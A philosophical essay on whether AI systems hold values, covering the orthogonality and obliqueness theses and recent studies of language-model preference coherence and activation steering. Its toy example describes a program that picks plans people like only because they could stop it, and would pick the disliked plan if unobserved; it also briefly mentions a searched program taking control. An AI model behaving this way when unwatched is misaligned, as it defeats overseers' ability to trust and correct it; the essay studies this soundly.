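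Smith's functional definition would make the woman's 0.9 a desire rather than an ordinary belief, because when she sees that the wallet is still in her bag, she does not lower the 0.9 but sets off to change what she sees. She also has an ordinary belief about the same subject, the 0.05 chance that he will get the wallet if she stays, which she *would* revise if she saw him coming. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer, who work on active inference, accept much of this. They argue that "belief" in these models is a technical term for any probability distribution, and that the models of decision-making contain separate elements that correspond to what we usually call beliefs and desires.

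They are right about models in which the preferred observations stay fixed. But in some versions the agent learns its preferences from what it repeatedly observes, so an unmet expectation will slowly fade. The women in Sen's research, who seem to have adapted their preferences to poor health care, may be a human example. A state that moves someone to change the world, but fades if the world stays the same for long enough, is neither a typical belief nor a typical desire.

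### The orthogonality thesis

If beliefs and desires are separate, it seems that a system could become extremely good at working things out without changing what it is trying to achieve. Bostrom (2012) makes a claim of this kind about artificial intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He thinks an artificial mind could have all of these skills and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

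Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also does not claim that it would be easy to give a machine any particular goal.

He compares the thesis with Hume's view that belief cannot motivate without desire. Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good, and that this discovery would make it stop counting sand. If Hume was right, the discovery alone could not do this. But Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume, so he describes several ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

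- The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motivation its beliefs produced.
- It might be as intelligent as we like and never acquire the beliefs that motivate.
- It might work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

The appeal to standing desires succeeds against Nagel, who claims only that some beliefs can produce motivation, but not against the view Mackie found in Plato, that knowledge of the good overrides every other inclination. Bostrom can answer that view only with a machine that never acquires this knowledge or has no beliefs at all. He can say that understanding what is good might require some ability besides skill in planning. This is plausible, but it follows partly from how he defines intelligence, so it doesn't help predict how a machine with that further ability would behave.

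Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, though the agony will feel as bad to him when it comes as it would to anyone. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at making plans.

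In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong directly defends a slightly narrower thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for it to use. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI would need an impossible amount of computing power, but given that power it could pursue almost any goal as well as any agent could. Armstrong then imagines asking such an agent to design a smaller one that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies his thesis has to say that for some goal this design must fail, and that a human society that badly wanted to build such a machine must also fail, even with a million years to work on it.

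Armstrong also argues from the variety of human motives. People have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, so he thinks we could build machines of human intelligence with any of their goals. He also points out that a man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task the gunman sets him, without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building a system that contains both the worker and the gunman. The gunman's part could be very simple, because it would only have to check progress and threaten the worker.

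But the man with the gun to his head does not want to do the task for its own sake. He wants to live, and he would stop if the gunman left. Armstrong can say that the *whole* system has the task as its final goal, but that system is a special kind of agent, with its intelligence in one part and its goal in another. He also remarks that we can always describe an agent as maximising some utility function, but this proves little. Being able to describe a system as wanting something does not show that it wants it, just as Meacham and Weisberg's cash machine is not a clerk.

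Armstrong argues more persuasively against convergence, the idea that every superintelligent machine we built would end up with one of a few goals. Convergence would have to happen despite the efforts of designers who wanted a machine to pursue some other goal. He notes that "all rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable, while "all highly efficient algorithms would carry out the same task" sounds absurd. We don't expect a chess program to switch to a different task as it gets better at chess.

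Many moral realists believe that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone happens to want. A realist may object that chess programs are too narrow to be a good comparison. She may argue that a machine able to reason about everything would discover mathematical truths, which no one can see or touch, and could presumably discover moral truths in the same way. If it were fully rational, it would then pursue what was worth pursuing. We can imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, but we would not expect a machine that reasoned well in general to reject it. The realist says that we can likewise imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about sand, but should not expect one. She can add that engineers mostly train machines rather than write goals into them, so they may be unable to give a machine a desire that further thought would never weaken.

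Parfit's man is a problem for this objection, although realists often cite him. He already knows that a Tuesday is a day like any other and that his pain will be just as bad, so he has no obvious further fact to learn. If he is irrational, he is failing to respond properly to facts he knows, and becoming better at mathematics might not change that. Reasoning can make a person's beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets of moral beliefs, and which one she reaches may depend on the beliefs she started with.

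A realist can reply that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths, as Parfit's readers grasp that the man's preference is absurd. But she still has to show that whoever grasps such a truth will act on it, which Humeans deny. If she says that a machine that did not act on it would not be fully rational, Bostrom can agree, since he claims only that it could be intelligent. Her objection is stronger as a prediction that the training that makes machines intelligent will usually make them care about what is good. This could be true even if a brilliant machine whose only goal is to count sand is possible, but supporting it requires evidence about how such machines develop.

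### The obliqueness thesis

Both Bostrom and the realist talk about goals as if they were clearly distinct from the rest of a mind. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubts that they are. She rejects both the idea that all agents' goals converge as they become more intelligent and a strong form of orthogonality, which says that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. According to her *obliqueness thesis*, agents do not divide neatly into beliefs, which reasoning settles, and values, which reasoning does not affect. An agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but not in a way that leads all agents to the same values.

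Taylor's argument starts from the limits of computation. No real agent can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world, so a less intelligent agent will have rough and often inconsistent preferences. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. He would pay a penny to swap juice for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea, and a third to swap tea for juice, ending up with his original juice and three pence less. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice such patterns and remove them. Taylor concludes that intelligence and values do not vary independently, since a very intelligent agent would be unlikely to have badly inconsistent values, and a very simple one could not have perfectly consistent ones.

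One objection is that this concerns only the form of an agent's values. An intelligent agent could consistently want paperclips or consistently want staples, so Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle would still be true. Taylor accepts that many goals would remain open, which is why she does not expect convergence. But removing an inconsistency can also change what an agent wants. The man has to give up one of his preferences, and consistency does not determine which. If thinking leads him to give up the preference for juice over tea, it has changed his values without showing that any other change would have been a mistake.

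Another critic points out that people often have goals they cannot achieve, so limited computing power need not limit what an agent wants. Taylor answers that it does limit which goals an agent can have. An animal that cannot do mathematics will not value an elegant proof. Bostrom and Armstrong both make exceptions for goals too complicated for the agent, so this example counts against the strong form of orthogonality more than against their versions.

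Taylor uses *logical induction*, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, as a model of limited reasoning. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them, by simulating a market in which more and more programs bet on which statements are true. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so their probabilities need never settle at 0 or 1. These statements resemble values, which evidence also seems unable to settle. But their probabilities change as the algorithm finds how they relate to other statements, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can't be proved or disproved. Taylor therefore sees no way to divide the algorithm into a part that reasoning will settle and a part that reasoning will never change.

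A Humean can answer that these are just beliefs held without proof. A probability does not make the algorithm do anything until someone connects it to a system that acts, and an engineer could store that system's goals separately. Taylor expects such simple divisions to fail in powerful systems, because a system that searches through enough programs may find one that has its own goals and takes control. This is a reason to doubt that the engineer's design would last, but the program that took control might still have goals separate from its beliefs.

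Taylor's argument from changing pictures of the world is harder to answer. People express their values in terms of what they think exists. A woman who wants above all to protect her family's souls may stop believing in souls. She might then want to protect their minds or their happiness, or feel that she has lost her purpose. Taylor knows of no satisfactory rule for translating old values into a new picture of the world. One critic replies that a few failed attempts are very weak evidence that no such rule exists. Even without a rule, a Humean can explain part of what happens. If the woman wanted to protect souls because she loved her family, that love may lead her to the new goal. If she wanted to save souls for its own sake, it is much harder to say which earlier desire guides her.

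Neither side can yet say how closely intelligence and values are connected. On a scale where 90 degrees would make them independent, Taylor guesses that they are about 3 degrees apart and another critic guesses 60, though Taylor admits that it is unclear what the number measures.

She also thinks human brains are too messy to divide into beliefs and values. Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), a short post from an AI company, gives everyday examples. People resist evidence that threatens their political values, and an engineer may overrate a plan for a new tool because the idea is his own. The post suggests that we stop treating such cases as noise in an otherwise tidy system and accept that people have to work to keep their beliefs and values apart.

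These examples show that beliefs and values affect each other, which most Humeans would accept. The engineer's pride may distort his opinion of the tool, but he can still discover that it does not work and be disappointed because he wanted it to work.

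## What it takes for a system to hold a value

An artificial system can represent what people value without acting on it. Suppose a program has to choose between two plans. For each plan, it has an estimate of the probability that people would approve and a task reward that measures how well the plan would do the job. Its engineers could make it choose the plan with the higher reward, without using the approval estimates. Or they could make it add ten times the estimated probability of approval to the reward and choose the plan with the higher total.

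| | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated approval | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| Task reward | 5 | 8 | |
| Score in the reward-only program | 5 | 8 | B |
| Score in the approval-weighted program | 5 + 9 = 14 | 8 + 2 = 10 | A |

The reward-only program picks B and, if asked whether people would like this plan, correctly reports that they probably would not. The approval-weighted program has the same estimates but picks A. This suggests that only the approval-weighted program values approval, though a single choice is weak evidence.

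If the engineers multiplied approval by four instead of ten, A would score 8.6 and B would score 8.8. The program would pick B, as the reward-only program does, even though approval still affects the scores. Someone could detect that effect by lowering B's reward to 7.5. B's score would fall to 8.3 and the program would switch to A, while the reward-only program would still pick B.

A program can also pick A without valuing approval for its own sake. Suppose it maximises only expected reward, and it uses the approval estimate as the probability that people will let a plan finish, since they tend to stop plans they dislike. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for A and 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for B, so it picks A. If it learned that nobody could stop it, it would pick B, whereas the approval-weighted program would still pick A.

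A program values approval for its own sake only if its estimates of approval can change what it chooses, even when approval serves no other purpose. Philosophers would disagree about whether this is enough.

### What the older theories imply

Hume, Plato and Aristotle wrote about people, animals and gods, and Gregory's theory is mainly about human desires, so any conclusion about these programs is an inference from their views.

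A Humean has the easiest task. The two programs have the same beliefs about approval but differ in a desire, and the best candidate for that desire is the number ten. It disposes the program towards plans that people like, and it does not fall when the program finds that people dislike a plan. The reward-only program would still pick B even if it became certain that everyone would approve of A and nobody would approve of B, as Hume would expect of knowledge without a passion. Sinhababu might hesitate to call the number a desire, because he also expects desires to bring pleasure and direct attention. The example is not evidence for Hume's account of people, because the engineers chose to store the estimates and the weight separately.

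Gregory identifies desires with beliefs about one's own reasons. The estimate of 0.9 is about what other people would approve of, so the reward-only program is not a counterexample to his theory. The program resembles Hare's amoralist, who uses "wrong" to mean what others call wrong. The final score is probably the closest thing in either program to a belief about reasons, since it sums up how much favours each plan and leads directly to a choice. On that reading, the reward-only program wants to carry out B, and wants to do so more than it wants to carry out A. But Gregory thinks many animals have only states that are *like* desires, and he would presumably attribute at most such states to a program that only adds and compares numbers.

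An Aristotelian would see something like a choice in the approval-weighted program, because its estimates and the weight it gives to approval together determine which plan it selects. But Aristotle thinks a good choice needs right desire as well as true reasoning, and people can approve of bad plans. The program cannot assess whether approval deserves that weight, or recognise that a plan is worth choosing for its own sake. Aristotle also treats desire as a power of living things that perceive, so a strict follower might deny that either program wants anything.

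Socrates claimed in the *Protagoras* that nobody knowingly takes the worse course, and he could say that the reward-only program doesn't either, because it ranks B above A. A Platonist would see little merit in the approval-weighted program, because Plato thinks that everyone wants what really is good, and approval is evidence only of what *seems* good to people. If grasping the good always brings an inclination towards it, a machine that described the good perfectly and ignored it would not have grasped it. No machine that engineers could build would then be a counterexample to the theory. But the Platonist, like an internalist faced with the amoralist, needs some evidence besides the lack of motivation that the machine lacks understanding.

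### Arguments that artificial systems have desires

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most philosophical theories of belief and desire, some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires. Their main examples are *language agents*, which combine a large language model with a program that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as sentences and gives the model the relevant ones when it plans. In 2023 Park and colleagues put several language agents built on GPT-3.5 in a simulated town, Smallville. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their answers to plan it.

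Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider several theories of what it is for this agent to want the party to happen:

- **Dispositional theories.** Robert Stalnaker identifies desires with dispositions to act on one's beliefs. The agent's invitations would help to bring about a party if its record of the town is accurate.
- **Interpretive theories.** Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that make rational sense of its behaviour. Without the goal of a party, an observer could hardly explain why the agent had all those conversations.
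- **Representational theories.** Jerry Fodor requires inner states that have a meaning, cause behaviour and roughly obey common-sense psychology. The agent's goal is an English sentence in a file, and it affects what the agent does.

Fodor's requirement that the state cause behaviour matters most for the two plans. Engineers could add the sentence "You want people to approve of your plans" to the reward-only program's files. If the program never read that file when choosing, the sentence would have meaning but would not be a desire.

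On some theories, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at it, so artificial systems have no desires if they feel nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it. They also discuss Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something, like Quinn's man with the radios, and being genuinely attracted to it, like someone who loves music. They suggest that a language agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition comes from reasoning towards its basic goals. This could explain why inviting a neighbour attracts the party planner, but not what would make the party itself attractive, since the planner's creators wrote that goal into its initial description.

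Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident about language models on their own, which may lack desires stable enough to make them agents. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) answers a similar worry. He defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. If attributing beliefs and desires to a system explains its behaviour well, he takes this as evidence that it has them, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Critics object that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or to different wordings of a question. Perhaps no stable states lie behind its answers, and it only produces text that is statistically likely to come next.

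List replies with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that accurate beliefs may help a system predict text, just as an accurate map helps a traveller. Training that rewards only prediction may therefore produce accurate beliefs as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely a question for experiment. List cites 2023 work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models represent places and dates in ways that remain stable when the prompt changes.

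This reply works better for beliefs than for desires. A model that represents where Prague is will predict text about Prague more accurately. Representing what people want will also help it predict what they write, but it doesn't have to want the same things. The approval estimates would be just as useful for prediction in the reward-only program as in the approval-weighted one.

List offers a more useful test in his account of controlling an action. An intention causes an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. In the approval-weighted program, the approval estimate for plan A meets both conditions. If the estimate had been 0.2, A would have scored 7 and lost to B. If it had been 0.9 and A's task reward had been 4 instead of 5, A would still have won by 13 to 10. In the reward-only program, changing the estimate makes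 no difference. The test identifies states that a system uses, but it does not sort them into beliefs and desires. The weight of ten passes as well as the estimate, since the program would pick B without that weight.

List also warns against finding agents everywhere. A chess computer picks the move with the highest score, but a rule linking each position to a move describes it equally well. He would presumably treat both two-plan programs the same way, because they are simpler still. They illustrate the difference between representing a value and using it, but neither is a convincing example of an agent.

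Other accounts, such as Schroeder's, tie desire to learning from reward, so it matters how the programs were trained. If the approval-weighted program was trained on task reward alone and an engineer added the weight of ten afterwards, a follower of Schroeder might deny that it wants approval, although it picks A. The follower might answer differently if approval had been the reward in training. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, but a model usually stops learning from ratings before the public uses it. Schroeder's theory is about brains that go on learning, so his followers would have to decide whether past training is enough. Butlin's distinction between learners that search ahead and simpler ones depends instead on how a program chooses.

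### Whether stated preferences are coherent and stable

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a ten per cent fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. They summarised each model's choices by assigning a utility to every outcome. As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the utilities fitted the choices well, and better for larger models. The pattern held across languages and wordings, and Mazeika's group concluded that value systems emerge in these models.

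Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is easy and that real values should extend to new cases. If a model prefers a cut in pollution to a new library, it should also prefer a larger cut to the library. They wrote better and worse versions of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, making a seven-step ladder for each. They asked models to choose between each step and each of 30 other outcomes, repeating every question 20 times. A model passed for a given ladder and rival outcome if it chose each better step at least as often as any worse one.

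Across 16 model versions, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1 per cent when it could reason before answering, and a version of GLM-4.5 without the usual later training scored lowest, at 10.1 per cent. The models could distinguish better steps from worse ones, choosing the better of two steps from the same ladder 97 per cent of the time on average. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, so these results do not support the idea that coherence grows with size.

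The test is strict because one small dip over seven steps counts as a failure, even if the curve rises overall, as most did. But it would also pass a model that ignored the steps and chose the outcome equally often at each one. Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the steps. Even so, the results make it hard to treat the utilities from one set of questions as a complete account of what a model values.

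Trhlik and colleagues varied the task in which a model made its choices. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some in answer to a bare question and others while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. In one experiment the models ranked 15 countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons between two settings for the same model and trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed most often, in 33 of 60 comparisons, while the small Llama-3.1-8B changed in 15.

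A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including lives saved in different regions. When the task changed, models kept the outcomes in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a model that valued one life in one region as much as two in another might value it as much as five in a different task.

The model's own values may change with the task, or it may be representing what a blogger or a journalist would choose. The choices alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Someone who ghostwrites speeches for rival politicians, for example, can express different preferences in each speech while her own values stay the same.

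A language model's judgements about someone else's values may be incoherent too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge numerically how much a described person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the inconsistencies were large. Such judgements correspond to the approval estimates in the two-plan example. If rewording the question lowered the estimate for plan A from 0.9 to 0.4, A would score 9 against B's 10, and the approval-weighted program would switch to B, the plan people dislike, even though it gave approval as much weight as before.

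### Whether models act on the values they state

People who say they value something usually make some effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for this in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first asked each model to choose between outcomes, such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies, and used its choices to work out how it ranked them. The rankings predicted 94 per cent of choices not used to produce them. Then they asked the model to write a competition entry, which could be an essay, a grant summary, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. Other language models compared the entries without seeing the prize.

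Entries written for a prize the model ranked high beat entries written for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of these comparisons, which is no better than chance. Entries written with the prospect of saving a thousand lives were no better than those written with nothing at stake. The models could have done better, because entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged the writer to make an effort. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

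By the standard of the two-plan example, these rankings look like the approval estimates in the reward-only program. But an agent's effort depends on what it believes as well as what it wants. A person who cared about a thousand lives would not work harder for them if she thought the prize was imaginary, and a model may also treat the prize as imaginary. The models did respond to some prizes, which counts against this explanation. When the prize was a harmful cause, the entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no prize. But the researchers chose causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, and the wording alone may have triggered a learned reaction.

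Other research has found that some behaviour does follow preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences were reflected in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, with mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In 2025 Ruoxi Xu and colleagues found that models often endorsed one position and acted on another. A ranking may therefore guide a model's recommendations but have no influence when it writes an essay.

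Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured models' beliefs separately from their decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. In one conversation they asked a model how likely the patient was to have the condition, and in another they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. From the probabilities and decisions together, they estimated how bad the model treated each kind of mistake as being, then compared these estimates with what the model said about how bad the mistakes were.

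Suppose a model's stated view is that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it cannot defer, it should diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 0.1, because at 0.1 a 0.9 chance of a false alarm is as bad as a 0.1 chance of a missed illness. If it diagnoses only above 0.5, it is acting as if the two mistakes were equally bad.

The models' decisions were fairly consistent with a single set of costs. But every model struggled to describe the costs that best explained its own decisions and to adopt different costs when a user specified them. The costs the researchers inferred from the decisions are better candidates for the values the models use than the costs the models stated.

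Models seem to report their beliefs more usefully than their values. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that, in the decision problems it covers, the idea of belief helps predict what highly capable models do, and that the probabilities these models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. By that criterion, the probabilities a model states may often be its beliefs, but the values it states may not be its desires.

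*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether preferences estimated from language models' answers to questions predict the outcomes of the last round of several games. Nothing comes after the last round, so poor planning could not explain a wrong prediction. The preferences concerned the model's own payment, its partner's payment, the inequality between the two payments, and the environment. The mismatch between prediction and play was most consistent for the model's own payment. For the partner's payment and the environment, it varied by game and model.

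### Changing the representation itself

Researchers who only observe behaviour have to infer what is happening inside a system. But an engineer could open the memory of the two-plan programs and change the approval estimate for plan A from 0.9 to 0.1. The reward-only program would still pick B. The approval-weighted program would score A at 6 and B at 10, and switch to B.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and used the choices to calculate a utility for each task. As a model reads a task, its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that would predict the utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the model's preferences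 at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. The sum also responded to changes in preference. When the prompt told the model that it adored cheese, tasks about cheese scored higher.

The sum might still be something that an observer can read but the model does not use, like the approval estimate in the reward-only program. To test this, the researchers changed Gemma's activations while it was choosing, raising the sum for one task and lowering it for the other. Depending on which task's sum they raised and by how much, Gemma's chance of choosing a given task ranged from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Equally large changes to the activations in a random direction had no effect. The researchers report this result for Gemma but not for Qwen, so the evidence that Qwen uses the representation is weaker, although its preferences were easier to predict.

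The sum also separated true statements from false ones in both models, so it may measure something broader than preference, such as whether a text is fitting for the model to produce. Changing the sum had the most effect at an earlier point in the network than where it predicted best, which suggests that the researchers were not always measuring exactly what Gemma uses.

Even if the sum measures preference, philosophers could disagree about what kind of state it is. A Humean could call the sum a belief about which task is better, and the model's disposition to choose the higher-scoring task a desire. Gregory's theory suggests that a belief about reasons could itself be the desire. Changing the sum shows that it helps cause the choice, which both sides can accept.

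It is also unclear whose preference the sum represents. Language models normally write as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make them play a different character. As the assistant, Gemma had a higher sum for harmless tasks than for harmful versions of them. When the prompt told it to be evil, the order reversed. Researchers could still control the model's choices by changing the sum, whether it was playing the assistant or one of several other characters.

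Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that even a lifelike marionette has no desires, because the explanation of each movement includes the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They say the same of characters in a novel. Their argument would also apply to the helpful assistant if it were a character and the model were its author. But an author has preferences besides those of her characters, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one set of preferences underlying those of all Gemma's characters. If the model has no aims apart from those of its characters, the comparison fails, and the assistant's preferences may belong to the model for as long as it plays the part.

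### Which values are in use

Gilg's experiment on Gemma gives the best evidence that a language model uses a representation of value, because changing the representation changed the model's choices accordingly. Yamin's estimated costs also describe values in use, but less directly, since the evidence comes from decisions rather than from any state inside the model. The stated costs show only that a model can describe a set of values. Ford's results concern values that a model attributes to someone else and do not show whether the model shares them.

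The rankings that Mazeika, Ajayi, and Zhou and Ackerman measured fall between these cases. A model that picks one outcome over another has acted on something, but its action is an answer to a question about outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the ranking also affected the models' essays or translations. The models may still have values, just as a woman who never mentions her uncle at work may still care about him. But a ranking that affects only answers about the ranking is close to what the reward-only program has.

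Newer models may differ. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of their cost, and Gilg and colleagues worked with open models whose activations they could change. Comparisons between models are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate on Ajayi's ladders, but the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices most when Trhlik and colleagues changed the task.

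None of these results shows whether a model values anything for its own sake. Gemma might favour a task only because doing it would please the user, just as one of the programs favoured plan A only to avoid being stopped. To test this, researchers could look for a sum of activations that tracks how much the user would approve, and raise or lower that sum while the model chooses between plans. In some trials the user would see the result and could reject it, and in others the model would have good evidence that nobody would ever see which plan it had chosen. If changing the sum altered the model's choices only when the user could reject the result, approval would be a means to something else. If it altered them just as much when nobody would see, the model would be behaving like the approval-weighted program.
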